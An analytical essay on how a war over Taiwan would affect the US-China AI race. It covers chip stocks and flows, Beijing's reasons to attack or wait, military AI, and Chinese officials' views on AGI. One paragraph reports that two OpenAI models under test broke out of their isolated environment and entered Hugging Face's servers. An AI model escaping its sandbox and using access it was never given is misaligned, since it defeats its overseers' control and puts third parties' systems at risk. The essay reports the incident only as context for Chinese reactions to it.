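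Finance and trade would contract at the same time. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cut world output by about 10 percent in its first year, China's by nearly 17 percent and America's by nearly 7 percent. American AI companies may be more exposed than the wider American economy, because they rely on investors who expect rapid growth, and their unfinished data centres would earn nothing if the chips never arrived. Companies that already had chips could charge more for them, though. Even if Beijing ordered its banks to keep funding chip factories, it couldn't compel Japanese or Dutch companies to supply the equipment.

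### An illustrative example of stock and flow

Most of the disagreement over who would gain from a war stems from the difference between the chips a country has (its stock) and the chips it adds each year (its flow). The numbers in this example are invented, though the starting ratio is close to Wang's estimate.

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and adds 10 a year, 9 of them from Taiwan. China has 1.5 units and adds 1 a year, 0.4 of it from Taiwan. Suppose also that a war stops the Taiwanese supply to both and changes nothing else.

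| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 to 1 |
| After two years without a war | 10 + (2 × 10) = 30 | 1.5 + (2 × 1) = 3.5 | 8.6 to 1 |
| After two years of war | 10 + (2 × 1) = 12 | 1.5 + (2 × 0.6) = 2.7 | 4.4 to 1 |

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that an invasion would hurt the West far more than China, and they want the United States to make more of its own AI chips. The example supports their claim about the size of the losses, since the United States ends up with 60 percent less compute than it would have had in peacetime and China with 23 percent less.

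But the United States still has more than four times as much compute as China. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* similarly suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its advantage, because China needs Taiwanese chips too, and because Washington would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. Its author is "pretty uncertain about this" and would like to see someone model it properly.

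Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore be right about the losses, and the post could be right about the lead. American companies that had planned for 30 units and got 12 would have to abandon many of their plans, and AGI might be delayed by years. For the balance of power, the ratio is probably a better guide than the size of the losses.

The ratio would keep falling as the war went on, because new chips would make up a growing share of each country's total. It would be 3.3 to 1 after five years and 2.4 to 1 after 15. If production stayed constant, the ratio could never fall below 1.7 to 1, the ratio of the two countries' domestic production.

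### What would reverse the lead

The same arithmetic shows roughly how wrong the assumptions would have to be for China to overtake the United States within two years.

| Change to the war example | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 2.7 | 4.4 to 1 |
| A third of China's original compute was rented abroad, and it loses access | 12 | 2.2 | 5.5 to 1 |
| The United States cannot package any new chips | 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 to 1 |
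| Attacks destroy half of America's original chips | 7 | 2.7 | 2.6 to 1 |
| China's factories make ten times as much from the start | 12 | 13.5 | 0.9 to 1 |
| China gets half of Taiwan's former output | 12 | 12.1 | 1 to 1 |

Failed packaging or sabotage would hurt the United States, but neither alone would put China ahead, while the two together could. If the United States lost half its original chips and could add no new ones, China would only have to triple its domestic production to catch up. But the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese factories and data centres, and China has fewer chips to lose.

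Without sabotage, Chinese factories would have to make, from the first day of the war, almost nine times as much as the example assumes. Judging by Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei, that is very unlikely before 2028. A longer war would lower the requirement, so over five years 4.5 times the assumed output would be enough.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reaches a gloomier result by assuming much faster Chinese growth. It simulates two fictional companies from *AI 2027*, and the American one starts with about a ninefold lead in compute. The invasion cuts the supply of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18, and both governments merge their countries' AI projects. In one version, with an invasion in November 2026, the Chinese company has caught up with the American one in total computing done by the end of 2028.

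The simulation assumes the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold every year despite the war. In the stock-and-flow example, that would mean adding 6 units in the first year from factories that make 0.6. The result is better read as a warning about how quickly growth can erode the advantage of a fixed stock than as a forecast.

The usual comparisons between Huawei and Nvidia can also overstate the American lead in a war. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia's output would collapse, and Huawei would then be competing with whatever Arizona could produce. If Huawei makes a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia does now, and Arizona can finish a tenth of Nvidia's present output, American production would be only 2.5 times Huawei's. If Arizona could finish just 4 percent, the two would be equal. American packaging plants and Chinese memory factories would therefore matter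 a lot in a long war, though not much in its first two years.

### What China could do with captured factories

In the example, China would catch up after two years if it got half of Taiwan's former output from the start, and would be well ahead by then if it got all of it. But China would probably get very little, even if the buildings survived the fighting. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says one side or the other would likely destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing in a shooting war.

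Taiwan's chip factories depend on a constant supply of foreign parts and services. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it has to maintain them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely if China invaded. The factories also need very pure chemicals, many of them from Japan. They need steady electricity too, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. A government that had joined sanctions against China would be unlikely to let its companies supply the parts, maintenance, chemicals or fuel.

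The staff would be even harder to replace. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly comes from its engineers' skill and from knowledge that only a few people hold. Some of these people would flee, and those who stayed might refuse to cooperate or work badly on purpose. Chinese engineers could still learn by taking the machines apart and questioning the remaining staff, which might speed up China's own chip industry over several years. But China would be very unlikely to produce millions of AI chips this way in the first years after an invasion.

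China might gain more from a settlement that kept Taiwan's chip factories running than from a war. The post raises the concern that Beijing could use a blockade, or the seizure of outlying islands, to force Washington to loosen export controls or give China access to TSMC's technology. If the factories kept running and China obtained a quarter of their output, after two years the United States would have about 26 units of compute and China 7.4, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. The American lead would be smaller than after two years of war, although both countries would have more than twice as much compute as they would in that scenario.

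## Would the AI race push Beijing to attack sooner or to wait?

The AI race gives Beijing one new reason to attack Taiwan soon, because American AI companies depend on the island's chips more now than they will later. It also gives Beijing reasons to wait, and in late 2026 those look stronger. An attack would be an unreliable way to stop American AI, and Chinese laboratories are still only months behind. The case for waiting could weaken if Chinese leaders became convinced they were about to fall behind for good.

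### The closing-window argument

In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who work at CSIS and Georgetown University, set out a four-step argument that the AI race could push Beijing to attack sooner.

1. The American lead in AI is narrow and depends on chips from Taiwan.
2. Export controls keep most of those chips from China, so China would lose less than it once would have if the factories stopped.
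3. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was close to a breakthrough and that their own efforts were falling short, they might look for ways to slow American AI, just as Washington has tried to slow China's.
4. Cutting off Taiwan's chips would do the most damage while American companies have no other source. As production moves abroad the effect shrinks, so Beijing would have a reason to act before about 2030.

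An attack could then serve two aims at once, unification and a more even race in AI.

The evidence is strongest for American dependence on Taiwan. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao notes in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Nvidia's next AI platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and that OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip. Trump expects the United States to have half the chip manufacturing business by 2029. Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment in American factories will make much difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

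The window also closes because a war in Taiwan cannot take away chips that American companies have already installed, a point Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't discuss. In the earlier stock-and-flow example, a war that starts immediately leaves the United States with 60 percent less compute after two years than it would have had in peacetime. If Beijing waits two years before attacking, the loss after two years of war is only 36 percent, even if no production has moved out of Taiwan. If Taiwan's share of new American chips has also fallen from 90 to 60 percent by the time of the attack, the loss is 24 percent. But these figures assume constant sales. If American purchases grow as fast as the installed stock, new chips stay just as important, and the window closes only as production moves out of Taiwan.

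There is a little evidence that people in China reason this way. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a research organisation under China's state planning agency, said that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, China must "seize TSMC". Chen also complained that the company was speeding up its move to the United States. *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris, 2024), a study published by the US Army War College, quotes the remark, which the Chinese government censored. But Chen was talking about sanctions and industry, not AGI, and Beijing denies that it wants Taiwan for its chip factories.

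Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point instead to China's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earth metals and magnets as a sign of growing willingness to escalate. The restrictions could equally show that Beijing has milder ways to retaliate. It can tighten or lift them within days, and they are much less likely than a blockade to start a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect this economic leverage to weaken over time, which would leave Beijing with fewer mild options.

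Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. A breakthrough has to be close enough to frighten Chinese leaders, but far enough away that stopping chip deliveries could still prevent it. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, it will do so largely on chips that companies already have, and at a time when American officials think the PLA is not ready to invade. If AGI comes in the late 2030s, American factories should be able to meet much more of the demand. The argument works best for a breakthrough between about 2028 and the early 2030s. Beijing could blockade the island or bomb the chip factories sooner, since neither requires a landing, but neither would by itself put Taiwan under Chinese control.

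Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also argue that politics will matter most to Beijing. Long before anyone worried about AGI, the Communist Party had staked its legitimacy on eventually resolving Taiwan's status. They list reasons for Xi to avoid the risk of an attack in the short term, including youth unemployment, a property slump and doubts about the PLA. He may also think AGI is overhyped, since China seems to concentrate on applying AI in areas such as robotics. On this account, AI could affect when Beijing attacks but is unlikely to be the reason it wants the island.

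### What is left of the silicon shield?

According to the silicon shield theory, Taiwan's chips protect the island because China needs them and so holds back from attacking, and because the United States needs them and so has a reason to defend Taiwan. Export controls weaken China's reason for restraint without reducing America's reason to fight.

McKinney and Harris argued in January 2024 that a war destroying TSMC would hurt China much less than before, because Washington had cut China off from the most advanced chips in October 2022. "Soon, nothing will be left to take away," they wrote. They thought Washington should have kept China dependent on Taiwanese chips for as long as possible, because preventing a war mattered more than slowing a competitor. They also argued that the silicon shield had become a "Silicon Magnet", because a country that can neither make nor buy something it needs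 may decide to take it.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, reply that capturing TSMC would defeat its own purpose. They accept that an invasion would make sense if TSMC could make its best chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, much as seizing Indonesia's oil fields made sense for Japan in the Second World War. But TSMC also depends on foreign suppliers, which China could not capture by invading Taiwan. McKinney and Harris call it "deeply naive" to assume that China could never put the factories to use. They note that a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workforce had already moved to China, and think Beijing could bribe or coerce many of the rest. Pham and Scholten are probably right about the first few years after an invasion.

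However, their argument doesn't rebut Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's. The fragility of the supply chain would be a reason for Beijing to leave TSMC's factories alone if it wanted to run them, but would make it easier to keep chips from American companies if that were Beijing's only goal.

China also has more left to lose than McKinney and Harris expected. Its laboratories still rely heavily on foreign chips, most of them made by TSMC. But Chinese leaders' expectations may matter more than how many chips they get this year. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade keeps the peace only when leaders expect it to continue. If Beijing believes Washington will eventually cut it off completely, it has little reason to hold back for the sake of today's sales.

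Beijing may be weakening the "shield" by reducing China's dependence on TSMC. Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on companies such as Huawei and Alibaba using foreign factories, including TSMC's, to make their advanced chips. Hsiao argues that a government intent on seizing TSMC would be unlikely to make its companies do without it. This is good evidence against the "magnet" theory, that TSMC gives Beijing a reason to invade. But if China stopped using TSMC for any reason, it would also have less to lose from a war.

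The AI race has given the United States a stronger reason to defend Taiwan. Hsiao thinks it has raised the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted Taiwan anyway. If Chinese leaders agree, they should expect a more determined American response now than they would have before the AI boom, at least until chip production has moved off the island.

### Is China's power peaking?

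The claim that Beijing is running out of time is older than the worry about AGI. In *Danger Zone* (2022), the American scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued that China's economic prospects were getting worse, so its leaders might see a last chance to take Taiwan. In the ChinaTalk interview *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)*, McKinney agrees but puts more weight on the timing of weapons programmes. China's military modernisation began in the 1990s and produced results around 2014. The United States, Japan and Taiwan started responding later, and many of their new weapons will not arrive until about 2030.

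Those weapons include around 100 B-21 bombers, which could sink ships in the strait from distant bases, and Japanese missiles for striking back at an attacker. Meanwhile, the US Navy was due by 2028 to retire four submarines that can each carry up to 154 cruise missiles. McKinney compares China's position to Germany's in 1914, when German leaders feared they could not win a war on two fronts once Russia had finished enlarging its army in 1917. In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris put the chance of a Chinese invasion within ten years towards the upper end of 51 to 80 percent, though they acknowledged that only 10 percent of specialists in a recent survey had called an invasion likely.

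All this depends on Chinese leaders expecting to be relatively weaker after about 2030, and the evidence for that is mixed. The economy has slowed and the population is shrinking, but McKinney and Harris themselves quote a Peking University economist who thinks the recent fall in births will take almost 20 years to have its full effect, which is no reason to hurry in 2027. China will also keep building weapons while its rivals catch up. According to Altman, Admiral Paparo told an audience in December that China's military build-up was "undeterrable" and that its confidence was growing. Leaders who become more confident every year have less reason to rush than leaders who think their country's power has peaked.

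AI makes the peaking-power argument more urgent, because an intelligence explosion in American laboratories could leave China behind within months, while ageing weakens a country over decades. A war could also hinder American AI development by stopping deliveries of chips, whereas it could not raise China's birth rate.

AI could also make Chinese leaders less pessimistic, because capable robots might make up for a shrinking workforce. The leaders may even expect China to benefit from the chip restrictions eventually. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded in 2022 that American pressure would hurt China in the short term but force it to build a more solid industry of its own. McKinney and Harris consider it plausible that China will catch up in the 2030s. Leaders who believed that would see China's current weakness as temporary and want to avoid a war until it had passed. However,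 AGI may arrive before China catches up.

### Beijing's reasons to wait

An attack might not bring the benefit claimed in the closing-window argument, because the United States would probably keep a large lead in compute for a few years. Beijing would also risk nuclear war for an uncertain delay. The physical evidence for this objection is good, but it is harder to know whether Chinese leaders accept it. US intelligence agencies do believe that Chinese officials understand how easily an invasion could fail.

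China also has peaceful ways to narrow the gap, including buying and renting chips, training on the outputs of American models and expanding Huawei's production. Hsiao writes that the Chinese company Moonshot "rattled" Washington and Wall Street when it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Spying might also help. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think it could make any lead in AI short-lived. If Beijing expects to steal the next breakthrough, it has less reason to bomb the factories that make the chips used to develop it.

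Beijing has this reason to wait only while it thinks it can close the gap. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) list three conditions under which the United States might build superintelligence without a serious risk of war with China. One is that China thinks its chance of winning the race is good enough that it doesn't attack. They consider this stability dangerous because it requires a close race in which both countries put almost all their AI resources into speed. The new controls on rented compute and distillation are meant to widen the American lead, but if they succeed, they will also make waiting less attractive to Beijing.

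Beijing's political reason to wait is the hope of a friendlier government in Taipei, which looks weaker since Taiwan's local elections on 28 November 2026. The ruling DPP, which rejects unification, went from controlling five cities and counties to ten, while the opposition held 11. The DPP may be becoming Taiwan's default ruling party, according to *Taiwan’s Local Election is Bad News for Beijing*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Its gains came largely at the expense of the Kuomintang, the party Beijing has used to try to work around President Lai's government. The Kuomintang's leader met Xi in April.

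AI may have contributed to this result. Demand for AI hardware has made Taiwan's economy grow very fast, and RUSI suggests that this makes it hard to accuse the DPP of sacrificing prosperity to ideology. Both the county at the centre of Taiwan's chip industry and the industrial city of Taichung switched to the DPP. The AI boom could therefore be reducing Beijing's hope of a peaceful settlement, separately from any fear of AGI.

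Local results are a poor guide to the January 2028 presidential election, though. The DPP did badly in the 2022 local elections and then won the presidency in 2024. Even then, as ChinaTalk's guests point out, about 60 percent of voters chose other candidates, and the DPP won because the two main opposition parties failed to unite. In 2026 voters cared less about China than about issues such as water safety and school meals, according to The Straits Times' *China responds to Taiwan local elections with new call for ‘reunification’* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026) finds that both main parties can claim some success, but that the DPP is better placed for 2028. Beijing still has a reason to wait and see how the presidential vote turns out, but it has less cause for optimism than it had in October.

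Beijing might also wait for American support for Taiwan to weaken. The Straits Times reported that three of the people who spoke to Reuters in October thought Beijing might want to see the result of the 2028 US election, because American voters increasingly dislike military action abroad. One official disagreed, saying Beijing sees Republicans and Democrats as largely aligned on Taiwan. Trump has treated arms sales as a bargaining chip, which gives Beijing reason to hope for a weaker commitment, but his policy could change quickly in a crisis.

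The spread of chip production strengthens this reason to wait. Once American companies can get most of their chips elsewhere, Washington will have one less reason to fight for Taiwan, though Beijing will no longer be able to damage American AI through the island. Hsiao, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick all believe the Chinese government cares more about Taiwan than about AI. If so, it might reasonably prefer to wait. But the United States could have much more powerful AI by then, and so might be far better able to defend Taiwan, even if it is less interested in doing so.

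### Could AI give the PLA a temporary edge?

The arguments so far concern what China might lose by waiting. AI could also open a window of opportunity for China if the PLA learned to use it in war before Taiwan and the United States did. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say the PLA is working hard to put AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and battlefield simulations. Frelinger and Mueller think a rival's fast-changing military AI could lead to aggression, so their strategy includes countering it.

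In an attack on Taiwan, swarms of cheap drones could find the island's air defences and use up their missiles. Software could match targets to weapons faster than staff officers can. Planning tools could help coordinate ships, aircraft and landing troops, which would be particularly useful to an army that has purged so many commanders. But no software has been trained on data from a real crossing of the strait, because there has never been one. Rendall and colleagues also warn that AI systems can overlook things people grasp intuitively and can be manipulated by adversaries.

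China could plausibly gain an edge in military AI over Taiwan alone. Chao and Bresnick (2026), in *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, find that Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips but its military is only starting to adopt AI. An edge over the United States is less plausible. Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts were worried about technical obstacles that could keep the PLA from making full use of AI. AI has improved a great deal since those articles appeared, but the experts had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own side's weakness, except perhaps to win funding.

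AI would not solve the PLA's transport problem either. It might protect the ships that carry the troops, but it wouldn't provide more ships. In 1944, American planners considered invading Taiwan, which Japan then held with about 98,000 soldiers. They wanted three attackers for every defender and decided that the operation would take too many resources. In the ChinaTalk interview, McKinney applies the same ratio to Taiwan's 169,000 active soldiers and gets a landing force of about half a million, which would mean landing some 50,000 troops a day. The ratio is crude, since missiles and aircraft could kill many defenders before the first landing.

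Even if military AI favoured China, Beijing would have reason to wait for as long as its advantage kept growing. The risk of attack would be greatest when Chinese leaders thought their advantage had peaked and American forces were about to catch up. They could easily misjudge that moment, because AI capability is hard to measure and Xi's officers may be afraid to tell him about software that doesn't work.

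### Would AI-enabled defences deter an attack?

Taiwan and the United States hope to use the same technology to make an invasion look hopeless. Paparo said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Thousands of drones in the air and at sea would attack the invasion fleet and delay it for about a month while other American forces arrived. The geography helps, and a drone costs far less than a ship. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes how Taiwan is building up its own drone industry, with products that range from exploding quadcopters to stealthy uncrewed boats.

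To deter Beijing, these weapons have to exist in large numbers, and Chinese planners have to believe that they will work. The Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 under its Replicator programme, but delivered hundreds. Campbell points to political and commercial hurdles in Taiwan. Taiwan's military has also barely begun to adopt AI, and will need time to learn how to use what it buys.

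A country can buy drones more quickly than bombers or submarines. McKinney wants Taiwan and its partners to stagger their new weapons to avoid a long gap that China could exploit, and recommends drones, mobile missiles, artillery and large numbers of mines. McKinney would also turn Taiwan's more than one million former conscripts into a trained reserve. By the 1944 ratio, China would then need to land more soldiers than the PLA has. If the build-up dragged on into the 2030s, Beijing would have another reason to strike early, before it was complete. If Taiwan had the drones and mines in place by 2028, most of the build-up would be finished before the PLA had recovered from its purges.

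Such defences would do less against a quarantine, because drones that can sink landing ships can't bring in natural gas, and Taipei would hesitate to use them against coast guard vessels inspecting customs papers. Better defences against invasion could therefore make slower forms of pressure more attractive to Beijing. Altman reports that Paparo made a similar distinction in December, when he said that American "overmatch" was deterring China from violent action against Taiwan, but that China was always testing the "gray zone" short of open war.

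## Do Chinese leaders expect AI to decide the balance of power?

China's leaders clearly regard AI as one of the most important technologies. There is much less public evidence that they expect AGI within a few years, and almost none that they think the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Fear of being overtaken by American AI would give them a reason to attack Taiwan early only if they held both beliefs.

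### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether Beijing is "AGI-pilled" may have any of three beliefs in mind.

| Belief | What a government that held it would probably do | What it would imply for Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| AI is important | Spread it through industry and the armed forces | Very little, since ships and electricity are important too |
| AGI is near | Rush to get chips, power stations and researchers | The island's chips matter more over the next few years |
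| The first country to get AGI gains a lasting advantage | Treat a rival's lead as a threat to its survival | Combined with the second belief, a motive for preventive war |

A leader might expect AGI in three years but also expect China to build its own six months after the Americans, in which case the balance of power might barely change. Another might think that AGI would let one country dominate the world, but not expect anyone to build it before 2050. With the numbers in the earlier model, even leaders who were certain that AGI was coming would stay at peace if they thought the winner had only an even chance of gaining a lasting advantage.

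### What Beijing does about AI

China's biggest AI policy of recent years is the "AI+" plan, which aims to use AI in manufacturing, scientific research and many other fields. Because it is state policy, it is strong evidence for the first belief. Thompson (2026) interviewed specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who called AI "far and away the technology they care the most about". But Sheehan thinks Xi values it for its uses across a huge number of industries. Americans tend to ask whether every new result means AGI is close, but Sheehan does not think China's political leadership starts from that question.

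Some of Beijing's choices would be odd for a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power in the next few years. It has apparently not merged the country's AI projects. Its regulators are considering a ban on using foreign factories to make advanced chips, although a government in a hurry would want its companies to get chips from any available source. It also lets companies give away their best models. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, praises Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu for publishing the full weights of their leading systems, which anyone, including Americans, can download and run.

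Each of these choices has another possible explanation. A company that is behind loses less than the leader would by publishing its model, and it gains customers. A ban on foreign factories might come from a fear that Washington will cut off supplies anyway. Low spending does not clearly show doubt about AGI, because China cannot buy chips that the United States refuses to sell. Thompson notes that experts used to insist that China was not putting significant capital and compute into AI meant to surpass human experts, but have become less certain.

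Zhou's essay hints at how the race can look from China. Zhou calls AI "first of all" an advanced tool made by people, and thinks the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. He also reports a common view in the industry that electricity, not chips, is now the main limit on computing, and lists China's energy-rich regions among the places where new data centres are clustering. Someone who believed all this would expect China's position to improve with time. But the essay came out through a reading club, so it is much weaker evidence of leaders' views than a government plan or a Party journal.

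Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This fits Beijing's public behaviour, but it doesn't establish what Chinese leaders believe. They could think a race to superintelligence would be decisive and still have too few chips to pursue it.

### Chinese companies are more convinced than the government

The best evidence for the second belief comes from China's AI companies. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain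 idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have started taking AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

Chinese AI companies don't seem to think coming second would be disastrous. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says they see themselves as "fast followers". He also thinks they are more focused on AGI than most people believe, though he told Thompson he was an outlier in this. The companies expect American laboratories to do the hard work on safety and security, and plan to build on it. That plan makes sense only if whoever is ahead cannot stop others from catching up.

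Many Chinese researchers also imagine a slower route to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, says they tend to think human-level intelligence requires interacting with the physical world through robots. Qian suspects that each country imagines the AGI its own strengths would produce, since China has factories but is short of chips, while the United States has chips but is short of factories. If Chinese officials agree with these researchers, they would expect power to shift gradually, which leaves room for bargains. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, a column in the Shanghai business outlet Yicai Global, also describes many obstacles between AGI and superintelligence.

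None of this is government policy. Founders also have reason to talk up AGI to investors, as their American counterparts do. Still, officials who want to know how AI will develop will presumably ask these founders.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qingyuan, 2026). Qingyuan writes that frontier models already show signs of "breaking free of human constraints", and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

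*Qiushi* is authoritative because the Party uses it to explain its thinking to its own officials. But an essay there is not a leadership decision, and the byline gives no post or institution. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is also looser than the English. Some Chinese readers understand it as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not mean AI improving itself faster and faster. However, the passage was not published by mistake, because *Qiushi*'s website ran it again on 27 November.

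The fear of losing control of AI was not new either. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official Chinese statements compiled in July, includes a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". The wording is clear enough, though MIRI's aims give it a reason to look for encouraging quotations.

The essay is mixed evidence for the second belief. It takes an intelligence explosion seriously, which is a step towards thinking AGI may be near. But Qingyuan gives no date, and proposes that governments start with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, build trust, and leave harder questions until later. Such a gradual plan suggests that Qingyuan doesn't expect AI to escape human control as soon as next year.

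There is even less evidence for the third belief. Qingyuan writes that AI is "profoundly reshaping" the international balance of power, and cites a widening gap in which a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, while most developing countries have no real say in the rules. Qingyuan is complaining about inequality, and never suggests that one country could win once and for all. Xi's own words would be stronger evidence than any essay, but in the passages Qingyuan quotes from Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi talks about "huge opportunities" and keeping AI safe, and mentions neither AGI nor a winner.

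The essay may also have had a diplomatic purpose. It came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and it promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body founded in Shanghai this year at China's initiative. Stressing the dangers of AI helps Beijing argue that the world needs such a body.

The warning about human survival is only partly reassuring for Taiwan. Chinese leaders who came to think that an American laboratory was about to lose control of its AI could have a motive for sabotage, even if they did not believe anyone would gain a lasting advantage. But Qingyuan recommends cooperation and does not call for slowing AI down.

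### How China has received American forecasts and breakthroughs

*AI 2027* reached Chinese readers within a day of its release in April 2025. The mainstream outlets Sina Finance and The Paper carried an article that gave the scenario's dates for AGI and superintelligence but left out everything about China. A discussion of the scenario on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew more than 155,000 views. Some commenters took the forecast seriously, while others called it semi-science fiction or objected to its treatment of China as an enemy. The scenario's website remained accessible in China, which may have been because the authorities didn't yet consider an AGI race a sensitive subject, or only because too few people were reading about it for censors to care.

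Chinese commentators reacted much more strongly to an American accident in July 2026. Two OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. In a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction. Zhong blamed American policy for leaving safety to the market, but insisted that the answer was "certainly not" to refuse to develop AI. A web commentary carries less authority than an essay in the printed journal, but both warn of the danger and support continuing to develop AI.

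In September, Chinese media reported a series of American warnings about AI. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site Guancha, treated an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as a serious alarm about people losing their understanding and control of AI. Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translated a report from the state-run Global Times on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Readers in Beijing can therefore easily find the claim that AGI is near, but that does not show that officials accept it.

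Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior Chinese official to write about AI's dangers in September. He runs the country's main civilian intelligence service. His essay, published on 13 September, listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that the essay put deepfakes and influence operations first and cyber threats second, and did not mention human extinction. Chen's leading public concern was stability at home, even though his service would presumably be among the first to hear of a breakthrough in an American laboratory.

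A Chinese scholar can also still publicly doubt that AI will transform the economy. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Jiang Yuhao, a scholar who does not speak for any ministry, responded in a Chinese policy journal that massive American investment had produced few gains in efficiency outside the technology industry.

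### Military writing

The PLA has held the first of the three beliefs for years. The most authoritative evidence is still the Central Committee's 2020 call for "intelligentisation", which does not depend on AGI. The defence experts in Bresnick's 2024 review had less authority, and they worried about technical obstacles. If they had expected AI to give China a decisive edge within a few years, they would probably have sounded more excited or more frightened.

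Qingyuan's short passage on military AI focuses on accidents and treats AI as a dangerous component of ordinary war. Qingyuan warns that automated command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

The American idea of a lasting AI advantage often draws on the history of the atomic bomb, a comparison some Chinese scholars reject. *Beyond the Nuclear Technology Analogy Trap* (Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, 2025) argues that it overlooks differences in how the two technologies work and affect security. The article adds that thinking of AI as a second Cold War leaves out every country except the two largest. It appeared in a Peking University journal with support from a state research fund, which shows that its argument is acceptable academic opinion but is little evidence of what generals read.

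### How Washington could change Beijing's mind

American officials argue for the third belief far more openly than Chinese ones do. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Sheehan describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as warning that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and subjugate it permanently. Sheehan doubts this and says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept. But a Chinese official could draw the same conclusion about what an American superintelligence could do to China.

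So far Beijing seems to see American warnings about AI as mostly self-interested. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. It appears to object partly to who was asking, since the Party's main newspaper had published a similar warning from a Chinese scientist in January. In that interview with People's Daily (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned against an AI "arms race" and said it would be better to slow down a little than to rush into disaster. Zeng was giving a personal opinion, but the editors chose to print it, and state media also translated it in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

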